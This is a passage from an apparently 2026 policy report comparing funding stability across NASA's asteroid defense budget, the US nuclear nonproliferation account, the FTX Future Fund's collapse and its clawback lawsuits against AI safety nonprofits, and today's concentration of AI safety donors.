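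Some of the recent problems are technical. GAO reports faults in the detector system and delays at a new test facility, which needed extra rounds of cleaning. The project team also found that it may need three observations, rather than two, to track an asteroid's orbit well enough. More money in 2023 might not have prevented any of these problems, but low reserves in 2026 and 2027 make them harder to deal with.

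Still, GAO finds the project within its official cost and schedule baseline. NASA supplied a better estimate in January 2026, but GAO won't report the difference until NASA formally approves the estimate. NASA usually measures cost overruns against the baseline, which it adopted only after the project's estimated cost had grown, so NEO Surveyor has no overrun by that measure.

The delay also leaves large asteroids undiscovered for longer. NASA requires the telescope to find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids above 140 metres in its first five years, and hopes to reach 90 percent after 10 to 12 years. Congress had asked NASA to reach 90 percent by 2020. If the telescope launches in September 2027, it would reach that goal between 2037 and 2039, about a year and a half later than under the 2021 schedule.

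### Why a planned fall differs from a cut

NASA's 2025 plan shows the asteroid defense budget falling sharply in fiscal 2028, when the NEO Surveyor telescope should be in space. NEO Surveyor accounts for the entire drop, so this is a planned decline after a project is completed rather than a cut to work that the agency still intends to do.

Whether a year's funding amounts to a cut depends on how much the work needs that year. NEO Surveyor's $90 million in 2023 was a cut because the project needed $174.2 million, regardless of what it had received in 2022. The $37.1 million planned for 2028 would be an eighth of the previous year's amount, but it could be enough to operate the telescope and study its data.

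Whether the planned funding for fiscal 2028 is enough depends on the launch date. The planned drop fits a launch in September 2027, the last month of fiscal 2027 and about the earliest possible date. If the launch slips to June 2028, which NASA's commitment allows, engineers will need pay for up to nine more months in fiscal 2028, when the plan covers little beyond operations. The project could use money left over from earlier years, but its reserves are already thin. Without more money, the planned decline would then amount to a cut, even with the 2028 figure unchanged.

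The proposals for 2027 also show that a lower amount in one year doesn't necessarily mean less money overall. The House committee proposed $283.7 million for the telescope, which is a minimum according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. That is $16.3 million less than in 2026 and $21.8 million less than NASA had planned for 2027. But Congress had already given the project $33.7 million more than requested in 2026. Over the two years, the project would receive $583.7 million, about $12 million more than NASA had planned, and sooner. According to AGU, the committee intends the amount to keep the launch on schedule.

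Forecasts of falling funding can also be wrong. In 2019, NASA projected $100 million for planetary defense in fiscal 2024, when DART would be over. The program received almost three times that much because the projection had left out the new infrared telescope. The 2028 figure could also prove too low if NASA starts another asteroid mission.

NASA currently has no funded successor to NEO Surveyor. Scientists have urged it to prepare a spacecraft that could quickly fly past a threatening asteroid to examine it, and have also proposed more deflection tests. According to the inspector general, the planetary defense office can't write a detailed long-term plan without knowing its future budget, while its superiors find it hard to commit money without such a plan. If nothing replaces NEO Surveyor, some of its engineers will probably move to other work, and a later asteroid mission would have to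 recruit a team again. A planned decline in funding can therefore harm a field even when it doesn't harm the project that has ended.

The search teams may also need more money just as the total falls. NEO Surveyor and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory should find far more asteroids than current telescopes, and many will need follow-up observations. Yet NASA's planned asteroid defense budget, excluding NEO Surveyor, rises only from $40.8 million in 2027 to $51.0 million in 2029, then drops back to $41.0 million in 2030.

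### How good a model is planetary defense?

Planetary defense has steady political support. Its budget rose or held roughly level every year from 2008 to 2019. In a 2023 Pew survey, six in ten Americans said that monitoring dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* reports clear support from both parties at a House hearing in May 2025. That support has limits, even for asteroid work. The 2026 budget request would have cancelled OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft on its way to the asteroid Apophis, which will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029. Congress gave the mission $20 million to continue. The planetary defense budget line doesn't include OSIRIS-APEX, so the line's total would not have shown the cancellation.

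The record suggests that Congress is unlikely to abandon planetary defense but can't be relied on to provide enough money on time. Congress set a deadline in 2005 without funding the work, and NASA didn't commit to building the necessary telescope until 2022. Even then, the project was getting only about half the money it had planned on for that fiscal year. Funding has been much steadier since 2024, but that is a short period just before launch, when cancelling a spacecraft makes the least sense.

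Ground-based searches have had the steadiest funding in the budget line, but that steadiness hasn't helped them much. The programme received $41.0 million outside NEO Surveyor in 2024, almost the same as the $40.5 million it received in total in 2014. US consumer prices rose by about a third over that period, so the money bought roughly a quarter less.

The inspector general blames "unstable funding" for much of NEO Surveyor's cost growth and delay. The first of the audit's six recommendations was that NASA commit to stable funding for the telescope.

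## The nuclear nonproliferation budget since the Cold War

The Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation account has not had the asteroid budget's recent swings, and its total has stayed close to $2.4 billion in fiscal 2025, in 2026 and in the request for 2027. But the uses of the money have changed far more than the amount. Around 2010, nearly a quarter of the account went to one factory that never opened.

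### What the account pays for

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and much of the account goes to keeping those materials away from people who might build one. Many research reactors once ran on highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, which justifies the 2027 budget request in detail, counts 111 reactors and isotope plants that the programme converted to safer fuel or confirmed as shut by the end of fiscal 2025. Other teams remove or dilute leftover material abroad. In 2027 they plan to ship a mobile melting system to Norway to dilute the country's last highly enriched uranium.

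Global Material Security protects nuclear material where it is stored and helps foreign police catch smugglers. It also deals with radioactive sources in hospitals and factories, which can't cause a nuclear explosion but could contaminate part of a city. Congress wants to eliminate every cesium blood irradiator in the United States by the end of 2027, and the programme had eliminated 389 of 436 by the end of 2025. A smaller office supports international inspectors and expects to review about 10,000 export licence applications in 2027.

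Research receives the largest share, about a third. The national laboratories build satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions and develop ways to spot secret weapons work or trace seized material to its source. The account also pays for the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, scientists who train to find and disable nuclear devices. The account's counterterrorism programme employs nuclear experts to assess what information frontier AI models contain about nuclear and radiological threats, so a little of this money pays for AI safety work.

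Comparing the account's totals over long periods requires care. Emergency response belonged to the weapons budget until fiscal 2016 (Nikitin 2024, *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*), so part of the account's later growth is only a transfer. Regular totals also leave out emergency money, such as the $161.3 million the nuclear agency received for work in Ukraine in fiscal 2023, on top of the account's $2,490 million.

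### Nunn-Lugar and the end of cooperation with Russia

US spending on nonproliferation grew quickly when the Soviet Union collapsed. The Soviets had roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons in 1991, and after a failed coup that August, nobody could be sure who would control them. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin, both Democrats, proposed letting the Pentagon spend $1 billion on aid to the Soviet Union. They dropped the plan when colleagues objected to foreign aid during an economic slump. Nunn then joined the Republican senator Richard Lugar on a smaller bill aimed at the weapons. The Senate approved it 86 to 8 in November, and it became law in December.

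The Nunn-Lugar law allowed the Pentagon to move up to $400 million from other parts of the defense budget but supplied no new money. Congress repeated the arrangement the next year. This made the program easier to pass but harder to run, because every dollar came at the expense of another defense office. Some of the authority to transfer money expired before the Pentagon used it. In fiscal 1994 Congress gave the program its own appropriation, which became the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction budget line.

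The programme paid to cut up missiles, bombers and submarines, and it helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus send all their nuclear warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. Funding to secure nuclear material at Russian sites moved to the Department of Energy's budget in fiscal 1996 and later became part of today's nonproliferation account.

Cooperative Threat Reduction received between about $300 million and $475 million a year from 1994 to 2010, then roughly $500 million a year through 2014. Russia, the program's main partner, declined to renew the original agreement, which expired in June 2013, and a narrower one replaced it. In late 2014, months after seizing Crimea, Russia told the United States that it would end most of the remaining joint work on securing Russian nuclear sites. Nikitin reports that Congress has also used appropriations acts since fiscal 2015 to bar the Energy Department's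 nonproliferation account from paying for certain activities in Russia, although the law allows waivers.

The Pentagon's budget line fell to about $365 million in fiscal 2015 and mostly stayed near $350 million through 2024. Russia's exit probably explains only part of the drop, since more than half the money was already going to biological threats, such as poorly secured disease laboratories in other countries. The biological work also gave the programme a reason to continue. Because consumer prices more than doubled between 1992 and 2024, $350 million now buys about two-fifths of what the first $400 million did.

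Congress funded nuclear nonproliferation for three decades, but a team that specialised in Russian missile silos would still have had to change specialty or employer. More money from Congress could not have prevented this, because the work depended on Russia's consent.

### The plutonium fuel plant

The largest change inside the Energy Department's account came from the construction of a plutonium fuel plant. The United States and Russia had each pledged to dispose of 34 metric tons of surplus weapons plutonium. The United States planned to mix its plutonium with uranium to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel for commercial power reactors. Construction of the plant began in 2007 at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, at an estimated cost of $4.8 billion.

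In fiscal 2010 the plant received about $500 million from a nonproliferation account of about $2.1 billion. By 2016 the Energy Department expected the plant to cost about $17 billion and to be finished in 2048 if it received $350 million a year. The Obama administration proposed ending the project in its 2017 budget, and the first Trump administration also wanted to stop it. South Carolina's members of Congress defended the plant, and Congress kept providing $335 million to $345 million a year from 2015 to 2018. That was a sixth to a fifth of the account, and it kept construction going but was too little to finish the plant in a reasonable time.

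Congress eventually allowed the department to abandon the plant, and construction ended in 2018 after about $5 billion of spending. The nonproliferation account still grew after losing its biggest project, from about $2.0 billion in fiscal 2018 to $2.2 billion in 2020. The plant's funding had become part of the base from which Congress set the next year's total, and other programmes expanded to use that money. NASA's asteroid budget, by contrast, should shrink once NEO Surveyor is in space.

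The replacement plan was to dilute the plutonium with an inert material and bury it in a New Mexico repository. A presidential order in May 2025 halted that plan too, except for plutonium that the government is legally obliged to remove from South Carolina. Within seven years, the policy had returned to making fuel. The Department of Energy now wants to offer 19.7 metric tons of surplus plutonium to private companies as reactor fuel and to keep other material for weapons.

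The 2027 request would also transfer gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium, to a Savannah River project that will make new plutonium cores for warheads. A Los Alamos facility that takes old cores apart would move to the weapons programme. The nonproliferation account would lose about half of its $147 million for managing surplus plutonium, largely because work that once disposed of weapons plutonium would instead help produce weapons.

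### What would change in 2027

The table shows how the account has changed since fiscal 2024, in millions of dollars. The 2024 figures come from Nikitin and the others from the Department of Energy.

| Programme | 2024 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing and reducing weapons-usable material | 496.0 | 328.0 | 265.8 |
| Global Material Security | 524.0 | 525.3 | 390.6 |
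| Nonproliferation and arms control | 212.4 | 212.0 | 214.5 |
| Research and development | 765.8 | 808.8 | 819.0 |
| Construction | 77.2 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Counterterrorism and incident response | 503.0 | 531.5 | 685.6 |
| Contractor pensions | 22.6 | 0.5 | 14.1 |
| Money left from earlier years | −20.0 | −49.0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,581.0 | 2,367.0 | 2,389.6 |

The 2027 request is for 1 percent more new money than Congress provided in 2026, but it would fund $26 million less work. In 2026 Congress funded $2,416 million of work and covered $49 million of it with money left from earlier years, while the 2027 request includes no leftover money. Some budget lines would lose a total of $250 million and others would gain a total of $223 million, so about a tenth of the account would change use in one year.

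Most of the increase would go to responding to nuclear threats or incidents. The emergency team's budget would rise by 20 percent and the budget for studying how to defeat nuclear devices by 35 percent. Funding for removing material from foreign countries would also grow, from $37.7 million to $68.9 million, partly to buy casks and a mobile crane for removing spent reactor fuel at short notice. But each of the three parts of Global Material Security would lose at least a quarter of its budget.

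The department explains the cut by saying that Congress gave Global Material Security more than the department had requested for 2026, and that the programme can carry out some of the extra projects in 2027. That is a plausible reason for a one-year cut, but the department plans a lasting one: $398.4 million for 2028, still 24 percent below the 2026 level, and only $422.8 million for 2031. The department also expects foreign partners to pay more and to take over maintenance of their own detection equipment sooner.

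House appropriators want to go further, with a bill that would give the whole account $2,084.8 million, 12 percent less than in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) quotes their aim of reducing "foreign long-term dependency on the United States". The House Appropriations Committee wants other countries to rely less on American money for work that includes reactor conversions abroad.

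The House proposed a similar cut for 2026, of $412 million, or 17 percent, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, but Congress settled on a cut of $29 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its Energy-Water bill for 2027 on November 12, but the two chambers have not yet agreed on a figure. As with NASA science, last year's outcome is a weak reason to doubt that the House figure will be enacted.

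### Why the account has lasted

The nonproliferation account has kept its funding under presidents of both parties. The White House's 2026 request for the account was only about 5 percent below the previous year's level, although the same administration tried to cut NASA by about a quarter two years in a row.

Permanent laboratories are one likely reason. Contractors employ about 60,000 people across the nuclear agency's sites, mostly at eight laboratories, plants and other facilities, according to the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview*. The weapons programme pays for most of that, so nonproliferation researchers can use buildings and specialists that would exist anyway. The nonproliferation account also pays to maintain rare skills. Its Nonproliferation Stewardship Program, which would receive $174.4 million in 2027, runs test facilities where staff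 learn how uranium enrichment works in practice, since few Americans now do such work.

Legal duties also help protect the budget, because the government has to support international inspections, watch for nuclear tests and meet deadlines such as the one for blood irradiators. Each year the armed services committees also write a defense authorization bill that covers these programmes. For 2027 both committees backed the full $2,389.6 million. Their bills don't provide money, but they put a second group of legislators on record in favour of the account. These legislators know the work and don't have to fit it under the appropriators' spending limit.

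Both parties support nonproliferation funding, though unevenly. At the House committee's meeting in May 2026, senior Democrats attacked the proposed cut. The Republican Dan Newhouse, whose district borders the Hanford nuclear site, defended the cut as slight but called it "imperative" that funding continue, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear lawmakers protest nonproliferation cuts during bill markup*. He also said that "appropriations is a negotiation", which suggests he didn't expect the House figure to be final.

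Because its money doesn't expire, the account is also less exposed to late appropriations. President Trump didn't sign the one for fiscal 2026 until January 23, 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). The drawback is that Congress can count unspent money against the next appropriation, as it did with $123 million in fiscal 2023.

The account's history can't establish that permanent laboratories, legal duties, yearly authorization and supporters in both parties make funding stable. These conditions have existed together for most of the account's life, so there is no long period without one of them to use as a comparison. Outside events also pushed the budget up. The account grew from under $1 billion in fiscal 2001 to more than $2 billion in 2010, and the fear of nuclear terrorism after the September 11 attacks explains that growth at least as well as the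 laboratories or committees do.

Individual programmes in the account have lost money despite the same advantages. Global Material Security spends more than 95 percent of its budget through national laboratories and American businesses, but it faces the deepest cut of any large programme in the 2027 request. An international agreement backed the plutonium project, but Russia suspended its part in 2016, and the United States has changed its disposal method twice since. Authorizing committees can end work as well as protect it. The nuclear agency received $20 million in fiscal 2023 for a biodefense programme at its laboratories and asked for $25 million for 2024. The defense authorization act for 2024 prohibited the programme, and its funding fell to zero.

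The much larger weapons programme may also have mixed effects on nonproliferation. Sharing laboratories with it makes expertise easier to keep, but the nonproliferation office must compete with it for scientists and for money in the same bill. Under the 2027 request, weapons funding would rise by 35 percent, and nonproliferation's share of the nuclear agency's budget would fall from 9.3 to 7.3 percent. The House bill would give weapons $1.7 billion more than in 2026 while cutting nonproliferation by $282 million.

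## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, a large new donor to AI safety, closed in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. A bankrupt donor's lawyers can also ask grantees to return money they have already spent, and two years later FTX's lawyers were still suing nonprofits over its donations. Congress can cut next year's nonproliferation budget, but it doesn't ask the laboratories to return what they spent last year.

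### Nine months of grants

The Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It pledged to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* (2023), which summarizes Reuters reporting. AI was one of about ten causes, which also included pandemic preparedness and the effective altruism movement.

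The staff wanted to learn how to give away large sums quickly. They held a three-week open call, received more than 1,700 applications and gave $27 million to 69 of them. They gave another $73 million to 25 projects they chose themselves. The rest of the money went through regrantors, outsiders who each had a budget to give away. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) announced the first 21, with budgets typically ranging from $250,000 to a few million dollars. By April there were more than 100. When a regrantor proposed a grant, the staff checked it mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours.

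AI safety researchers depended heavily on the regrantors, who made grants faster than a federal agency could have. By mid-June, regrantors had made 60 of the Fund's 76 AI grants and supplied $11 million of the $20 million awarded.

The Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by mid-June, and its total had reached about $160 million by September. The two totals are consistent, because in June the staff expected to make roughly $25 million of further grants soon. Both cover all causes and probably include grants that the Fund had approved but not fully paid. AI's share was 15 percent in June. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter item citing figures from the *New York Times*, puts the money earmarked for AI safety at $30 million, which is just under a fifth of the September total. The real share may have been somewhat higher, since some of the money for effective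 altruism probably also supported AI safety researchers.

In early November the news site CoinDesk reported on the ties between FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, much of which FTX had already spent, invested or given away. On November 10 the Fund's team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned in an open letter (Reynolds, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). They wrote that the Fund would probably be unable to honor many of its committed grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

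### Promises and plans

Some grantees never received money that FTX had promised them. A doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge told Reuters that he had to drop out because his funding never came. Anyone with a binding grant agreement could file a claim in the bankruptcy as an unsecured creditor, but such claims take years and may pay nothing.

The news organisation ProPublica (2022) had received $1.6 million of a three-year, $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation for reporting on biosecurity and pandemics. It gave up the remaining $3.4 million and agreed in 2023 to return the $1.6 million.

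Other people had made plans around money that FTX had not yet promised to specific recipients. The Fund had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors, who had used only $31 million by mid-June. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, finished buying a conference venue on November 4, a week before the bankruptcy. Lightcone's director later guessed that the project made sense even without FTX, but that nobody would have risked funding it if FTX had not existed.

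The shortage also affected groups that had never applied to FTX. Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining donor, said it expected to raise its standard for new grants.

### How a bankrupt donor's estate recovers a grant

The managers of a bankrupt company's estate collect its remaining assets for creditors. In the United States, they can use two kinds of legal claim to claw back a grant.

A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, a period that began on August 13, 2022 for FTX. These claims are meant to stop a failing company from paying favoured creditors in full while the others get little. The estate has to show, among other things, that the payment settled a debt the company already owed. An instalment under a signed grant agreement arguably meets that requirement, but an unexpected gift does not. Lawyers gave grantees quite different estimates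 of how likely such claims were to succeed against them.

A fraudulent transfer claim reaches back two years under federal law, and commonly four under state law. Despite the name, the recipient need not have done anything wrong. The estate can win by showing either that the company intended to cheat its creditors or that it was insolvent and received less than fair value for its money. Grants are easy to challenge because a charity gives its donor nothing of financial value in return. The charity's employees and landlord are much safer because they supplied work or office space in exchange for their wages or rent.

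Routing a grant through another organisation doesn't necessarily protect it. FTX's nonprofit foundation, which paid some of the grants, did not file for bankruptcy. But the law allows a bankruptcy estate to pursue money that the first recipient has passed on to someone else.

Suppose the five-person research group that costs $75,000 a month had signed a $900,000 grant agreement with FTX, which paid half on March 1, 2022, and half on September 1. By November 11, the group would have spent about $625,000, leaving it with $275,000 of the grant and $150,000 in savings.

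The September payment arrived 71 days before the filing, so the estate can bring either kind of claim, though it can recover the money only once. The March payment arrived 255 days before the filing, too early for a preference claim but within the two years for a fraudulent transfer claim. The group has $425,000. It would owe $450,000 if the estate won only the preference claim, and $900,000 if the estate won on both payments.

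Lightcone was in roughly this position. Its director, Oliver Habryka, discussed the case on the Effective Altruism Forum, where another user listed the six transfers in the estate's complaint. They ran from March 3 to October 3, 2022, and three fell within the last 90 days.

### What the estate got back

Robert Cleary, a court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, describes the recovery effort in *FTX Examiners Initial Report Filed with Delaware Bankruptcy Court May 23 2024* (Cleary, 2024). FTX's lawyers contacted more than 300 nonprofits that had together received over $200 million. That exceeds the Future Fund's total because it includes donations from other parts of FTX. The estate collected about $70 million, roughly a third, from just over 50 of the nonprofits without going to court.

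The lawyers started with the largest donations and concluded that pursuing the smallest would cost more than it would recover. The Future Fund's own figures make this plausible. As of June 2022, its 41 grants of $500,000 or more totaled $109 million, while its 119 grants below $50,000 totaled only $2 million. *FTX Examiner Report*, a note from Open Philanthropy's lawyers, says that many people with grants below $50,000 still received letters demanding repayment. Such letters cost almost nothing to send, but a recipient may need to hire a bankruptcy lawyer to answer one.

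Effective Ventures, then the parent organisation of several effective altruism charities, paid the largest publicly known settlement of any grantee. *EV updates* reports a payment of $26,786,503, equal to everything Effective Ventures had received from FTX in 2022. That is more than a third of what the estate had collected from nonprofits by early 2024. Effective Ventures' American arm owed $22.5 million of the total. In return, according to a commenter in a discussion started by Habryka, the estate dropped its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. Most of that money dated from more than four years before the bankruptcy, so the estate might well have lost in court. Effective Ventures also decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, which it expected to take one to two years.

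The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human interests, could give up its FTX grant more easily. *Funding from FTX* (2022) announced that ARC's $1.25 million grant belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC called the decision straightforward because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters ready to fill the gap. It set the money aside and by 2024 had returned it, less legal and administrative expenses.

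The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022. In October 2023 the FTX estate asked the court for a subpoena, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The motion sought records of payments and contracts, not yet repayment. Cleary mentions only one such motion against a nonprofit, probably this one.

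BERI, a nonprofit that supports research on existential risk, returned all of its FTX money after settlement proceedings.

Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX failed. Habryka says Lightcone then ran out of money and stayed in debt until around the third quarter of 2023. It offered the FTX estate about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 it held in assets and cash. The estate rejected the offer without a counteroffer and sued for about $5 million, which included a deposit of about $1 million that FTX had put down for a property purchase. Habryka says the deposit never belonged to Lightcone.

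Habryka also admits to leaving some of the estate's messages unanswered for months on the advice of several lawyers, and now thinks this was something of a mistake. Lightcone returned around half of its FTX funding and spent another 15 percent on legal fees, according to its 2024 fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, which Pollock quotes in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*. On $4 million, that would be about $2 million returned and $600,000 in legal fees. The case also took most of Lightcone's director's energy for a year.

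The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to file claims. White reports that as the deadline approached in November 2024, the estate filed more than thirty lawsuits within a few days, several against nonprofits and political committees. By then it expected to repay its customers in full. In May, Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024) had reported that the vast majority would probably receive about 118 percent of what FTX owed them. That percentage is based on the dollar value of their accounts when FTX failed, so customers who had held bitcoin missed most of its later rise.

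### The rescue grants

Soon after the collapse, Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community. They could apply if FTX had promised them money it never paid, or if they had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. To save time, Open Philanthropy told applicants to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund and write nothing new. It aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner in urgent cases, but warned of possible delays.

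The programme did not guarantee replacement funding. Open Philanthropy held applications to its usual standard, which it was about to raise, and warned that it might reject a sizeable share, though it promised to give some weight to continuity. It also invited other donors who might contribute more than $250,000 to join the effort.

ARC probably benefited. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1.25 million to ARC over two years, and its *Alignment Research Center* page dates the grant to November 2022. Open Philanthropy described the grant as general support, but the amount matches the sum ARC had decided to return.

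Open Philanthropy did not expect to insure grantees against clawbacks. An estate is more likely to sue a small charity, and less likely to accept a low settlement, if it knows that a rich donor will pay. But a guarantee would have let grantees keep working without worry, and many would never have needed to make a claim. Habryka later asked Open Philanthropy for money to return to FTX's creditors, and it declined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Lightcone barely enough in 2023 to cover its existing debts. Effective Ventures did find money for its settlement, part of it from at least one donor who agreed to that use. Habryka guesses that this donor was Open Philanthropy.

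### Why the Anthropic stake wasn't a grant

*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* counts more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. FTX spent $500 million of that on shares in Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, so treating the whole sum as AI safety grants overstates FTX's giving almost eighteenfold.

FTX had received shares for its money, so the estate could sell them to other investors and didn't need a refund from Anthropic. In 2024 it sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). FTX had paid about $333 million for those shares. Fortune (2025) lists the sale among the reasons the estate could repay much more than its advisers had first expected. Anthropic kept the $500 million.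 Some of it presumably paid for safety research, but FTX had invested in the company as a whole, including its work on more capable models.

### Ordinary donor risk and fraud

An honest donor can also lose a fortune, and its grantees would then lose their unpaid instalments and abandon plans that depended on future grants. They could face clawbacks too, since the estate of an insolvent company can recover gifts without proving fraud. The Future Fund's grantees were especially exposed because the Fund depended on one young company. According to Cleary, FTX had publicly committed at least 1 percent of its fee revenue to its foundation. In practice, the foundation's grants came from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the company's own.

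The fraud made the grantees' position worse. A 1998 federal law protects some charitable donations from clawback, but only donations by individuals who did not intend to defraud creditors. Extending the law to companies would therefore not have protected FTX's grantees. The fraud also left them with a moral problem that an ordinary bankruptcy might not have caused, because the money may have belonged to customers who never agreed to give it away.

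Habryka thinks bankruptcy law treats charities badly, and notes that some judges who ruled against charities have called for changes. A commenter replied that a charity at least got some work done with the money, while the fraud's victims got nothing from the donation. Shortening the period clawbacks cover would also encourage owners of a failing company to give its money away before creditors could claim it. Lightcone received all of its FTX money within about seven months.

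Better checks on donors would help with some risks, but few small grantees could have uncovered this fraud. Cleary reports that one of FTX's professional auditors identified the mixing of customer money as a significant fraud risk, then failed to investigate many unusual transactions that would have revealed it. A research group could more realistically have limited its losses by keeping reserves and finding a second donor. ARC, which had other supporters and most of its grant left, suffered little apparent damage. Lightcone had already spent its grant on the work FTX wanted to fund, so it was in a much weaker position when the estate asked for the money back.

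## Dependence on a few large donors since FTX

FTX's collapse left AI safety with one very large donor, Open Philanthropy, and a few much smaller ones. The field now has more donors and far more money, but Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, still provides more than half of the publicly known donations.

### Who gives now

The table shows what the main donors gave to AI safety in 2025 and may give in 2026, in millions of dollars. The amounts come from the November 2026 edition of Manifund's donor list, and many are estimates.

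| Funder | 2025 | Share of total | 2026 (expected) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 6% | 138 | 7% |
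| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025. That total covers all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, so other donors' share of the AI safety money may be higher or lower.

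The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes model safety, the effects of AI on young people, and defences against biological and computer attacks. By November 1 it had not published a list of recipients.

Longview advises wealthy people on their giving, so most of the money it moves is theirs. Its $200 million was a target in hiring materials it has since taken down. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million across all its interests, which include animal welfare, AI misuse and cooperation between AI systems. Astralis pools gifts from more than a dozen donors and mainly supports work in Europe and Asia. By August it had raised more than $60 million of the $100 million it hoped for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises giving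 for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and since 2026 also for Moskovitz.

### If the largest donor stopped

Without Coefficient, the 2025 total would fall from $566 million to $157 million, and the 2026 total from $1,852 million to $852 million. That reduced 2026 total is still about 50% more than all the listed donors gave in 2025. On these figures, the field could survive losing its largest donor much better than it could have a year earlier. Groups that had hired people because of Coefficient's larger grants would still have to lay many of them off.

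This test looks only at one donor. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, takes account of all of them. It is the sum of the squares of the donors' shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Summing the squares of donors' shares of funding gives an index of concentration, which is 1 for a single donor and 0.25 for four equal donors. For the donors on Manifund's list, the index was 0.54 in 2025, of which Coefficient's share alone contributed 0.52. For 2026 it would be 0.33. This is equivalent to going from 1.8 equal donors to 3.0. Both index values are above 0.18, the level above which American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated.

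Both results depend on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's $409 million for 2025 includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks generally. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million instead lowers its share to 69 percent. For 2026, Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, while Coefficient describes it as money for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding and counts biosecurity separately. If a quarter of the billion went to other risks, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 47 percent.

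The estimates for other donors matter more. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2026 and Longview only repeated its 2025 giving, Coefficient's share would be 68 percent, barely lower than the year before. Most of the apparent fall in Coefficient's share therefore comes from two amounts that nobody outside those organisations can yet check. The missing 2025 figure for Astralis also makes the fall look slightly larger than it was.

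Moskovitz gives through several organisations on the list, so counting them as separate funders hides some of the dependence. He is funding $29.0 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Tallinn is funding $34.1 million. In 2025, before Moskovitz joined, the fund recommended $34.3 million, so nearly all its growth came from the fortune that already supports Coefficient.

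Moskovitz is also putting about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform that distributes several donors' money. Adding his gifts through both to Coefficient's brings the combined share to 56 percent of the 2026 total. But some of Coefficient's money comes from other donors. If they supply a fifth of it, as they did across all causes in 2025, his and Tuna's share is about 45 percent.

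NASA's asteroid programme has a Herfindahl index of 1, because Congress is its only funder, yet it has outlasted many AI safety funds. A high index means one donor's decision to cut funding could do great damage, but it doesn't measure how likely that decision is. Congress has never come close to going bankrupt the way FTX did, and voters can remove its members if they neglect something the public cares about. Coefficient has been a reliable donor for a decade, but it has no legal duty to continue.

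Coefficient would also be hard to replace. No other current donor gives enough to offer Coefficient's grantees the kind of help that Open Philanthropy offered FTX's. The OpenAI Foundation probably has the assets to do so, but in November its AI resilience programme had only three publicly named staff, and AI safety groups had no way to apply.

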